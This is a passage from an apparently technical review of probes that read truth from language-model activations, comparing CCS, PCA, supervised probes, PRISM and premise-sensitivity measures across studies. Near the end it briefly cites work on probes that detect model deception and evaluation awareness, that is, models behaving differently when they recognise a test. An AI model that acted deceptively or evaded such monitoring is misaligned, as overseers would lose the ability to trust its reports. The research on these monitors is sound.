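In the experiments with added words and opinions, the researchers put a competing feature into the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to compare three templates that someone might choose without intending to add a competing feature. The default template asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. The literal template first tells the model to interpret each question literally, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. The professor template gives the same instructions but presents them as instructions to a Professor Smith.

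In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were inaccurate under the default template and did better under the other two, with the largest gains for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic in T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy in T5-11B mostly stayed at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read literally "shouldn't matter" if the methods were detecting knowledge, and conclude that the methods respond to irrelevant details of the prompt.

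That inference assumes that the instruction leaves the model's own assessment unchanged. But a warning about myths could lead the model to compute more about whether an answer is true, or make the result more prominent at the last token. The instruction can also change what the question means. "Seven years of bad luck" is the right answer if someone asks what happens after you break a mirror according to superstition, but the wrong answer if they ask what will actually happen. If both readings are reasonable, a probe's output could change and be correct both times. The argument is stronger for questions with only one reasonable reading.

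Laurito and colleagues found many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA, so they repeated the comparison on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, fitting separate unsupervised probes for each template. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
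| Model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

Logistic regression does equally well under all three templates, so the activations under the default template seem to contain about as much readable information about truth as the others. PCA gains 13 points from the instruction, most likely because the instruction makes truth more prominent without adding readable information about it. This supports the claim that unsupervised methods tend to find the most prominent feature. It also suggests that the default scores are low because these methods fail to find the truth feature, not because the model lacks the knowledge.

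Laurito and colleagues instead think that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself, for example by leading the model to simulate a more careful speaker. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because logistic regression could be using a different direction under each template. The instruction seems to have done more than make the model better informed, since the professor template made Mistral-7B's own answers seven points less accurate while making CCS ten points more accurate.

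### How many accurate probes are there?

The prompt has more influence over which feature the probe finds if many features in the activations could satisfy the loss. Burns suggested that there might be few enough for researchers to list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own.

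To look for alternatives, Roger fitted a CCS probe, then another that could use only directions perpendicular to the first, and continued in this way for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the second probe reached 91%, compared with 92% for the first.

These may not be 20 different features. Burns replied that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many directions will separate them. He added that directions which sort the texts the same way are equivalent for his purposes. Roger also removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, and found that the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But removing that direction makes the two averages equal, which usually makes a linear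 probe fail even if the activations contain several separate features, so the experiment can't show how many there are.

Some of Roger's other results favour CCS. When he trained a single probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, it was nearly as accurate as probes trained on each dataset separately. A quirk of one dataset's wording would be unlikely to transfer to the others, so with ordinary prompts CCS seems to find something that the tasks share. His random-weight probes also succeeded on easier datasets, which suggests that this shared feature is prominent enough for even an untrained direction to pick up part of it. Their success also means that 50% is too low a baseline for judging what the CCS loss contributes.

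The endings that Roger added to GPT-J's prompts, such as "That's right!", must have disrupted CCS in a different way from "Banana" and "Shed". Each ending was the same for every question, so it gave the probe no new feature to learn. It probably made truth less prominent at the token the probe read. The same endings had no effect on CCS in UnifiedQA's encoder.

### Removing the distracting feature

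Laurito and colleagues propose a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each contrast pair and group pairs with similar averages. They then normalise the activations within each group, again treating the two answer words separately, and fit the probe to the normalised activations.

In the formula for "Banana" and "Shed", the average of a pair is $d\,b$, because the other terms have opposite signs in the two halves and cancel. Pairs with different added words therefore fall into different groups. Within the "Banana" group, the unwanted term $(ad)\,u$ is the same for every text with a given answer word, so subtracting the group's average removes it but leaves the truth term, which varies within the group.

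The table shows the accuracy in per cent on film reviews for Mistral-7B. Logistic regression gives a rough upper limit.

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

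The method also usually helped in the five other models that Laurito and colleagues tested with random words. The gains were smaller with Alice's opinion, and in Phi-2 the method made the probes worse. Her opinion may not explain all of the original loss in Mistral-7B, since the researchers report that it influenced only a few of the CCS probes there.

Cluster normalisation works only if the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. That assumption could easily fail for film reviews, because the model reads the whole review before the answer word and may encode its sentiment in both halves of the pair. If the pairs were then grouped by sentiment, $s$ would be constant within each group, and normalisation would remove the truth signal. Laurito and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. On the default, literal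 and professor templates, their method changed average accuracy by at most one point, as one would expect, since those templates add no feature that varies between questions.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic distractions on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the model represents the character's agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

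They also used a set of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched that label better. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, all methods except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. So the prompt affects which feature is prominent but doesn't always decide which one the probe finds, and asking for the truth may not be enough. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on part of their tests and did not think it meaningfully changed their conclusions.

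The opposite problem arises when nothing leads the model to represent the desired feature prominently. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels without human help. In one test, the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than random guessing.

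### Consistency between opposite statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend CCS, which compares two answers to the same statement. Their polarity-aware version also compares a statement with its opposite, or with one that expresses a contrasting view. For example, they pair "Women are effective leaders in many fields", which they class as safe, with "Women are too emotional to lead", which they class as harmful.

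They add "Yes" and "No" to both statements, which gives four texts, and apply a CCS probe to each. Let $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ those for the harmful one. They compute two scores:

$$\text{PC}=\tfrac12\big[(p^{+}-r^{-})^2+(p^{-}-r^{+})^2\big]\cdot\mathrm{sign}(p^{+}-r^{+})\cdot\mathrm{sign}(r^{-}-p^{-})$$

$$\text{CI}=p^{+}r^{+}+p^{-}r^{-}$$

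A probe that accepts the safe statement should also reject the harmful one, so $p^{+}$ should be close to $r^{-}$ and polar consistency (PC) close to zero. A negative value means the probe prefers one statement when the text ends in "Yes" and the other when it ends in "No". The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. With outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, PC is about 0.001 and CI is 0.17.

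Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, the scores were similar whether the pairs used only strict negation or included rephrased statements, with mean differences of 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. When they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the differences grew to 0.274 and 0.322, so the scores respond to negation. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and lower, less variable scores.

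Like the CCS loss, these scores can't identify truth. Any yes/no feature that takes opposite values on the two statements gives a PC and a CI of zero. In the dataset of strict negations, a probe that only detected the word "not" would come close to that, although it would separate safe from harmful statements with an accuracy of only about 53%. Sadiekh and colleagues also report accuracy, which would expose such a probe but not one that detected offensiveness instead of falsehood. The contradiction index is also hard to interpret on its own. In the larger models, its median was 0.41 where accuracy was at least 75%, not far below the 0.5 that a probe gets by always outputting 0.5.

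The researchers present their method as a way to evaluate probes and do not claim that it improves their accuracy. They kept the "Yes" and "No" endings fixed, so their results don't measure sensitivity to templates. Computing the two scores separately for each template would flag wordings under which a probe contradicts itself, but it would miss those under which the probe consistently follows the wrong feature.

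## Whether labelled training removes the dependence on wording

The objections in the previous section concern probes trained without truth labels. Labels indicate which feature a supervised probe should follow, and logistic regression stayed accurate on the film reviews that ended in "Banana" or "Shed". But the labels only cover the training texts, so a supervised probe can still fail on a new wording. The model may represent truth along a different direction under that wording, in which case a probe retrained on it would work. Or the model may represent truth less clearly, in which case retraining wouldn't help much. Both produce the same drop in accuracy, so only retraining can distinguish them.

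### What an instruction does to the truth direction

Poulis and colleagues tested how a supervised truth direction changes when the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. They trained logistic-regression probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Six of their nine tasks use facts about cities: plain statements, negated statements, pairs joined by "and", and three kinds of counting statement, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The other three use equations with one, two or three operations. False equations are off by at most 10, so the model can't reject them as absurd.

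Besides the bare statement and "Is the following correct?", the researchers used three other questions: one about whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE, and two about whether the model is able to evaluate it (one for facts and one for arithmetic). None of these questions adds information about the statement, so if truth had a single direction, using them should not change that direction.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for bare statements and for "Is the following correct?" had a low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers, and for the plain, negated and joined statements they were almost perpendicular. For counting and arithmetic, they became more similar in the last layers. The directions for different questions, however, were closely aligned with each other. Asking for a judgement therefore seems to change the direction much more than rewording the question does.

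Probes trained on bare statements often did worse when Poulis and colleagues tested them on the same statements with the question added. On plain and negated statements, AUROC fell sharply in some layers but not in others, and on counting statements the drop was consistently large. Arithmetic probes lost less. Their largest drop was at layer 12 on one-operation equations, where the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even on the template it was trained on.

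The question both lengthens the prompt and asks for a judgement. To separate these effects, the researchers tried two other openings of the same length. With "Green table running bright.", truth became readable at much the same layers as with no prefix. "Read the following sentence." changed the layers at which truth became readable, but it did not produce the same transfer between tasks as the question about correctness. So part of the effect comes from giving any instruction, and part from asking about truth.

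Including the question in both training and testing could improve transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without a question and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the gain was instead clearest in transfer from counting statements to simple facts, so the best instruction for one model family may not be the best for another.

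The question did not help probes transfer to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting over five, although one trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues think the model solves the two-city version by comparing two facts instead of counting. They acknowledge that their harder statements are longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

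### Negation, "and", "or" and questions

A probe that works nearly perfectly on its training data can fail completely on negated statements. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on plain statements was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. One direction in these layers separates true from false but reverses when the statement contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, compared with 0.1 for a direction that does not reverse. The two were about equal at layer 12. By the middle layers, the direction that does not reverse was dominant, and the probe worked on negated statements too.

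Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute differences in transfer to model capability. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting transfer as successful if AUROC exceeded 0.5. Probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the stronger models, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

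A probe that scores 0.55 exceeds 0.5 but is still nearly useless. Bao and colleagues also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the direction that reverses with "not" is still as strong as the one that doesn't. Some failures that look like limits of the model may therefore come from probing too early a layer. That explanation works less well for Llama-2-7B, where they found little separation between true and false statements at any layer for five of the six topics.

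They then trained probes on both plain and negated statements and applied them to new formats in Llama-3.1-8B. All four probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. The probes also worked on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model supplied its own answers. Worked examples before the question generally improved AUROC. Giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference on MMLU, so the probes seemed to respond to the final answer rather than the text as a whole. Probes trained on simple statements even did better on MMLU than most probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that clear training examples can matter more than matching the test format.

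But a better ranking did not always bring better probabilities. Bao and colleagues used one probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, keeping those it rated more than 50% likely to be true. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%, with 80% of the answers kept. These figures imply that the probe rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers, and that only about 20% of the answers it rejected were right. The threshold learned on plain statements was evidently too low for trivia answers, and a few labelled answers in the new format could have been enough to correct it.

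### Unfamiliar wording

Retraining could repair many of these failures, because the activations still separate true from false in the new format. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues tested whether this separation holds when the statement itself is written in an unfamiliar form. They inserted typos or stray punctuation, reversed the clause order to imitate Yoda's speech, translated statements into French and Spanish, or negated them and switched the labels. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a drop in AUROC can't come from applying a direction learned on the original statements to altered ones.

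They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. For a text with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u)=\exp\left\{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\right\}$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. To check that perplexity reflects a model's training data, Haller and colleagues used OLMo, whose training data are public. Versions of the dataset with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in OLMo's training data (correlation −0.69).

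For each model and dataset, they fitted a line that predicts AUROC from average perplexity across the altered versions. They used a linear probe, a small neural network as a non-linear probe, and a method that asks the model directly after six worked examples. On simple true-false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all three started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The standardised slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for asking the model. (The paper's appendix gives the first two the other way round, but the difference is well within their standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.)

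These slopes are useful for comparisons but hard to interpret on their own. If both variables had a standard deviation of 1, the slope would equal the correlation and could not be below −1, but some slopes in the study are below −1. The table gives slopes for other datasets and models.

| Model | Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
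| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | True-False | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Gemma-3-4B | True-False | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

In the 8B model, changes in wording affected probes less than answers to direct questions on TruthfulQA. The two were affected about equally on OpenBookQA (a set of science questions) and MMLU. In the 70B model, changes in wording affected the direct answers less. This is evidence against the claim that probes are generally steadier than the model's own answers.

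The Gemma-3 models show almost no decline in AUROC. This could mean that their probes are robust to wording or that the probes never worked, since an AUROC that starts at 0.5 has little room to fall. The second explanation is worth checking because several of the linear probe's slopes for Gemma are exactly zero, with a standard error of zero. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of the comparison of model sizes for a similar reason.

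Perplexity also doesn't explain all the changes in AUROC, since translation lowered AUROC considerably but barely changed perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the retrained probes' AUROC, which supports the view that the activations contain the truth of negated statements and that older probes failed on negation because of the direction they had learned.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. The probes lost AUROC about as fast on the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form as on the full set. But some of the alterations may stop the model from understanding the statement. The harshest version inserts a punctuation mark after every five characters, and a one-letter typo can change the facts by turning Iran into Iraq. The researchers also chose which layer to probe using the unaltered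 text. If the model needs more layers to make sense of damaged text, this choice exaggerates the loss.

The alterations Haller and colleagues used are also very different from the ordinary templates that Burns and colleagues varied. Haller and colleagues chose not to rely on natural paraphrases because they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Their result shows that labelled training can't always compensate for strange text, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of switching between two sensible wordings of the same question.

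### Choosing the prompt on purpose

If some prompts make truth easier to read, one could use such a prompt every time. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach in PRISM, a method meant to help supervised probes work on new topics. The last activation after a bare statement mainly serves to predict how the text continues, which may have little to do with whether the statement is true. PRISM therefore puts each statement inside a question about its truth, in both training and testing, so that the next word is likely to be an answer.

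To choose the question, Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the variation in the activations lies along the truth direction. With $\theta$ the mass-mean direction and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations, they compute

$$R=\frac{\theta^{T}\Sigma\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}\,\mathrm{Trace}(\Sigma)}$$

We can see what this rewards with the rough model from the first section, in which an activation is $m+y\,v$ plus noise. With equal numbers of true and false statements, and noise that is unrelated to truth,

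$$R=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^{2}+\sigma_v^{2}}{\mathrm{Trace}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$. A prompt that increases the gap between true and false raises $R$, but so does one that adds unrelated variation in the same direction. Bao and colleagues choose layers by the ratio of the variance between the two classes to the variance within them, which would avoid this problem.

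Zhang and colleagues wrote one question by hand and had GPT-4o generate ten variants. They kept the one with the highest $R$: "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" Its $R$ was 0.151, compared with 0.073 for bare statements. They then ran two tests on a mass-mean probe and a small neural network. One test used topics that the probes had not seen in training. The other trained the probes on plain statements and tested them on negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or". The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

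| Model | Probe | New topics, bare | New topics, PRISM | New forms, bare | New forms, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mass-mean | 55.7 | 75.2 | 49.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Neural network | 65.6 | 77.4 | 50.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Mass-mean | 54.6 | 78.9 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Neural network | 68.6 | 79.9 | 57.1 | 70.7 |

The handwritten question also made the directions for different topics more alike, raising their average cosine from 0.46 to 0.79 in the 7B model. The neural network's accuracy on negated statements in that model rose from 48.6% to 73.5%. Bao and colleagues had found no transfer to negation in this model with bare statements, so that failure seems to depend on the prompt as well as on the model's capability. Accuracy on "or" statements in the 7B model stayed close to chance.

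Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from a better-placed threshold, which wouldn't affect AUROC. Zhang and colleagues also report AUROC for answers that the 7B model wrote to TruthfulQA questions. On these answers, PRISM raised the neural network's AUROC by 3 to 6 points, depending on how strictly they were marked, and the mass-mean probe's by 12 to 18. The benefit is therefore real, but for the neural network, the better probe, it looks smaller than the table suggests.

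Most of the gain comes from asking a question at all, rather than from which question is asked. With the mass-mean probe on new topics in the 7B model, accuracy ranged from 69.3% to 77.5% across the ten questions. The mean was 73.0%, compared with 55.7% for bare statements. The selected question came third, 2.3 points above the mean. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between $R$ and accuracy, but this includes the bare statement as an eleventh point. For the ten questions alone, the correlation calculated from their figures is 0.56, which could be due to chance with so few points ($p\approx0.09$). They also averaged $R$ over all six topics, including those used for testing, but the choice of question added too little for this to have inflated the results much.

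PRISM's gains are compatible with the losses that Poulis and colleagues found, because PRISM uses the question in both training and testing, while the losses occurred when only the test prompts included it. But the gains may be smaller in newer models. In all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, probes for simple facts already transferred well between plain, negated and joined statements without a question in the prompt.

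### Noise to remove or a setting to optimise

One interpretation is that these prompt effects are noise, because all sensible wordings are about the same fact and a good probe should be unaffected by the differences. The remedy would then be to vary the wording in the training data so that it can't help predict the label. Studies of probes for other properties show that this can work. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. A standard labelled probe classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as tests when they were formatted like a benchmark. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained on four additional writing styles also worked on styles they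 had not seen.

The other reading treats the prompt as a setting, like the choice of layer. On this view, some prompts lead the model to compute more about whether a statement is true, so researchers should find the best prompt and keep using it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of probes that detect deception, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training dataset 2.5%. The prompt mattered a lot there, but this doesn't settle which reading is right, because noise can also have a large effect.

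For truth probes, the evidence so far suggests that some changes in wording act like a setting and others like noise. Asking the model to judge a statement, rather than only showing it, changes the probe's direction substantially and can improve transfer, while random words of the same length do not have the same effect. Differences between such questions look more like noise. Their directions are closely aligned, and choosing among them gained PRISM about 2 points, compared with 17 for asking an average question.

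A stronger test would be to train and test a supervised probe separately under each prompt, using the same statements. If every prompt gave the same AUROC, they would all contain the same readable information, and varied training data should be enough to remove the dependence on wording. Laurito and colleagues found roughly this on CommonClaim, where logistic regression did equally well under all three of their templates. If some prompts gave a higher AUROC, and did so again on new topics and models, optimising the prompt would make sense. Zhang and colleagues report only an average over topics for each of their ten questions, so it is unclear whether the best question for one topic is also the best for another.

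Even if a prompt reliably improved AUROC, the probe might only be reading the answer the model is about to give, because the last activation after "Is the following correct?" comes just before the model's "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues found that the 7B model's own answers were right only 61.7% of the time, well below the probes, and concluded that the activations contain more information than the answers. But they counted an answer as "Yes" whenever that word was more probable than "No". Villuri and colleagues showed that a model with a constant preference for one word can score poorly this way even when its answer probabilities rank true statements above false ones.

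Testing the probe on statements that the model judges wrongly, as Mallen and colleagues did with their "quirky" models, would show whether the question makes truth itself easier to detect or only the answer the model is about to give. If it makes truth easier to detect, the probe should improve on these statements too. If it only makes the answer easier to detect, the probe will do worse on them, even while its overall accuracy rises.

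## Which changes in context should move a truth probe

Most of the experiments so far count a change in the probe's score as an error, because the statement stays the same while the text around it changes. On a third view, this standard is too strict, because an earlier sentence can be evidence for or against a later one. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true if we have just read that four children are playing in some water. A good probe's score, on this view, should change with relevant context but not with irrelevant context.

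### What a premise should do to a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief. It should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Coherence means roughly obeying the rules of probability. It also means that sentences with the same meaning get the same score, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence still allows a sentence's score to change in response to relevant evidence, because the rules of probability allow evidence to make a sentence more or less likely.

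Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, turned this idea into a set of measurements. They call the sentence being judged the hypothesis, $H$, and the sentence before it the premise, $Q$. Suppose the premise falsely claims that December is not in winter for New York, and the hypothesis is that New York's days are shortest in December. They distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might be reading:

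- A prior belief, $P(H)$, ignores the premise, so the hypothesis keeps its high score.
- A conditional belief, $P(H\mid Q)$, takes the premise as given, so the score falls.
- A marginal belief, $\sum_{\tau}P(H,Q=\tau)$, relies on the model's own view of whether the premise is true. The model can reject the false claim and keep the score high.

By the rules of probability, the sum in the marginal belief equals $P(H)$, so for an ideal reasoner the marginal belief would equal the prior. The distinction makes sense only for a model that doesn't take winter into account until the text mentions it. Even a false claim about winter could lead such a model to take the relevant fact into account.

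Schouten and colleagues treat conditional and marginal beliefs as equally valid. Which one a probe should measure depends on its purpose. Someone checking whether a summary follows from a document would want a probe that takes the document as given. That probe would be unsuitable for finding falsehoods, because if it classifies a false premise as true, it will also classify whatever follows from that premise as true.

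### Premises that matter and premises that don't

The experiments used Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. One dataset, EntailmentBank, pairs school science questions with facts that support the correct answer. For example, one question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the hypothesis is that one of the two answers is correct or incorrect. These facts may well already be encoded in the models.

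The other dataset, SNLI, contains sentences about photographs. The prompt describes a photograph the model can't see, and the hypothesis is a further claim about it, such as "The children are wet." Without the description, the model can't reliably tell whether the claim is true.

Schouten and colleagues scored each hypothesis in five contexts:

- with no premise;
- with the premise called correct (affirmed);
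- with the premise called incorrect (negated);
- with an unrelated premise;
- with a scrambled premise, in which random letters replace the original ones. "Fog is made of water droplets" becomes "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk".

In SNLI, the prompt also says that the unrelated or scrambled description belongs to a second, unrelated picture.

They trained one set of probes on hypotheses alone and another on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises, then tested both sets in all five contexts. The probes read the full stop after the word "correct" or "incorrect". The supervised ones were logistic regression and the mass-mean probe. CCS often failed to settle on a good solution on these data, so the researchers also introduced a variant called contrast-consistent reflection (CCR). It looks for a unit direction $\theta$ for which the two activations in a contrast pair are mirror images, by minimising

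$$\lVert x^{+}-(I-2\theta\theta^{T})x^{-}\rVert^{2}$$

averaged over the pairs. The matrix in brackets reflects $x^{-}$ in the plane perpendicular to $\theta$. Always outputting 0.5 is not a solution here, so the method needs no separate confidence loss.

### The premise effect and the four error scores

Let $p_0$ be the probe's score for a hypothesis with no premise, and let $p_{+}$, $p_{-}$, $p_{u}$ and $p_{s}$ be its scores after an affirmed, negated, unrelated and scrambled premise. The premise effect is

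$$\mathrm{PE}=p_{+}-p_0$$

and a probe's premise sensitivity is the average size of this effect. Probes differ in how strongly they respond to premises, so Schouten and colleagues express each error as a multiple of the premise effect:

$$E_1=\frac{|p_{s}-p_0|}{|\mathrm{PE}|},\qquad E_2=\frac{|p_{u}-p_0|}{|\mathrm{PE}|}$$

$$E_3=\max\left\{\frac{p_{-}-p_0}{\mathrm{PE}},\,0\right\},\qquad E_4=\frac{|p_{-}-p_{+}|}{|\mathrm{PE}|}$$

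$E_1$ and $E_2$ measure the response to text that should have no effect. If $E_1$ is 1, scrambled letters move the score as far as the real premise does. $E_3$ is the error for a conditional belief. Calling a supporting premise incorrect shouldn't raise the hypothesis's score, so $E_3$ is positive when the negated premise moves the score in the same direction as the affirmed one. $E_4$ is the error for a marginal belief, which shouldn't depend on whether the text calls the premise correct or incorrect.

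$E_3$ and $E_4$ cannot both be zero. Write $r=(p_{-}-p_0)/\mathrm{PE}$ for the effect of the negated premise as a multiple of the effect of the affirmed one. Then $E_3=\max\{r,0\}$ and $E_4=|r-1|$, which gives

$$E_3+E_4=\begin{cases}1-r & \text{if } r<0\\ 1 & \text{if } 0\le r\le 1\\ 2r-1 & \text{if } r>1\end{cases}$$

The sum is therefore at least 1. A probe that treats both versions of the premise alike has $r=1$, so $E_3$ is 1 and $E_4$ is 0. A probe that ignores negated premises has $r=0$, so $E_3$ is 0 and $E_4$ is 1. If $r$ is above 1, the negated premise supports the hypothesis more than the affirmed one does, which makes no sense for either kind of belief.

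The logistic-regression probe at layer 18 of Llama-2 7B, trained with premises on EntailmentBank, gives entailed hypotheses (those that follow from the premise) an average score of 0.92 after an affirmed premise and 0.60 after a negated one. With no premise, the average over all hypotheses is 0.50. If we use these averages directly, the premise effect is $0.92-0.50=0.42$, $E_3$ is $0.10/0.42\approx0.24$ and $E_4$ is $0.32/0.42\approx0.76$.

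The published values are 0.08 for $E_3$ and 1.16 for $E_4$. One likely reason for the difference is that the figure of 0.50 combines entailed and contradicted hypotheses. The model can probably answer many of the science questions unaided, so entailed hypotheses should score above 0.50 even without a premise. If they averaged 0.64, the premise effect would be 0.28 and the negated premise would lower the score by 0.04. $E_3$ would then be 0 and $E_4$ about 1.14, close to the published figures, which are trimmed averages of the ratios for individual items. So this probe mostly behaves as a conditional belief should, although it responds far more to an affirmed premise than to a negated one.

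### How the probes responded

The table gives the results for logistic regression at the layer where it was most accurate.

| Model | Dataset | Trained with premises? | Accuracy (%) | $E_1$ (scrambled) | $E_2$ (unrelated) | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | EntailmentBank | No | 93 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| 7B | EntailmentBank | Yes | 96 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| 7B | SNLI | No | 84 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
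| 7B | SNLI | Yes | 94 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 13B | EntailmentBank | No | 93 | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| 13B | EntailmentBank | Yes | 98 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 13B | SNLI | No | 93 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 13B | SNLI | Yes | 98 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Probes trained without premises still respond to them. In the 7B model on EntailmentBank, the output of such a probe after an affirmed premise averages 0.78 for entailed hypotheses and 0.24 for contradicted ones. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to premises. The model may still have a separate representation of whether a hypothesis is true without the premise, but these probes did not detect one.

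These probes also respond to text that should make no difference. In the 7B model, scrambled premises moved the score about as far as real ones, and in the 13B model on EntailmentBank they moved it almost twice as far. The model's own answers have a similar problem, with an $E_1$ of 0.96 and an $E_2$ of 0.90 for the 7B model on EntailmentBank.

However, an $E_1$ near 1 can have two causes. If a probe's score fluctuates by a similar amount whenever any text comes first, real and scrambled premises will move it equally and $E_1$ will typically be about 1. This could be true of the CCR probe trained without premises on SNLI in the 7B model. Its average score is 0.53 for entailed hypotheses and 0.47 for contradicted ones, so the premise's meaning barely affects it. It still reaches 63% accuracy, probably because some SNLI labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. The premise's meaning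 clearly does affect the logistic-regression probes, since real premises push the scores of entailed and contradicted hypotheses apart. For these probes, a high $E_1$ means that irrelevant text moves the score as much as real premises do, even though real premises move it substantially and in the correct direction.

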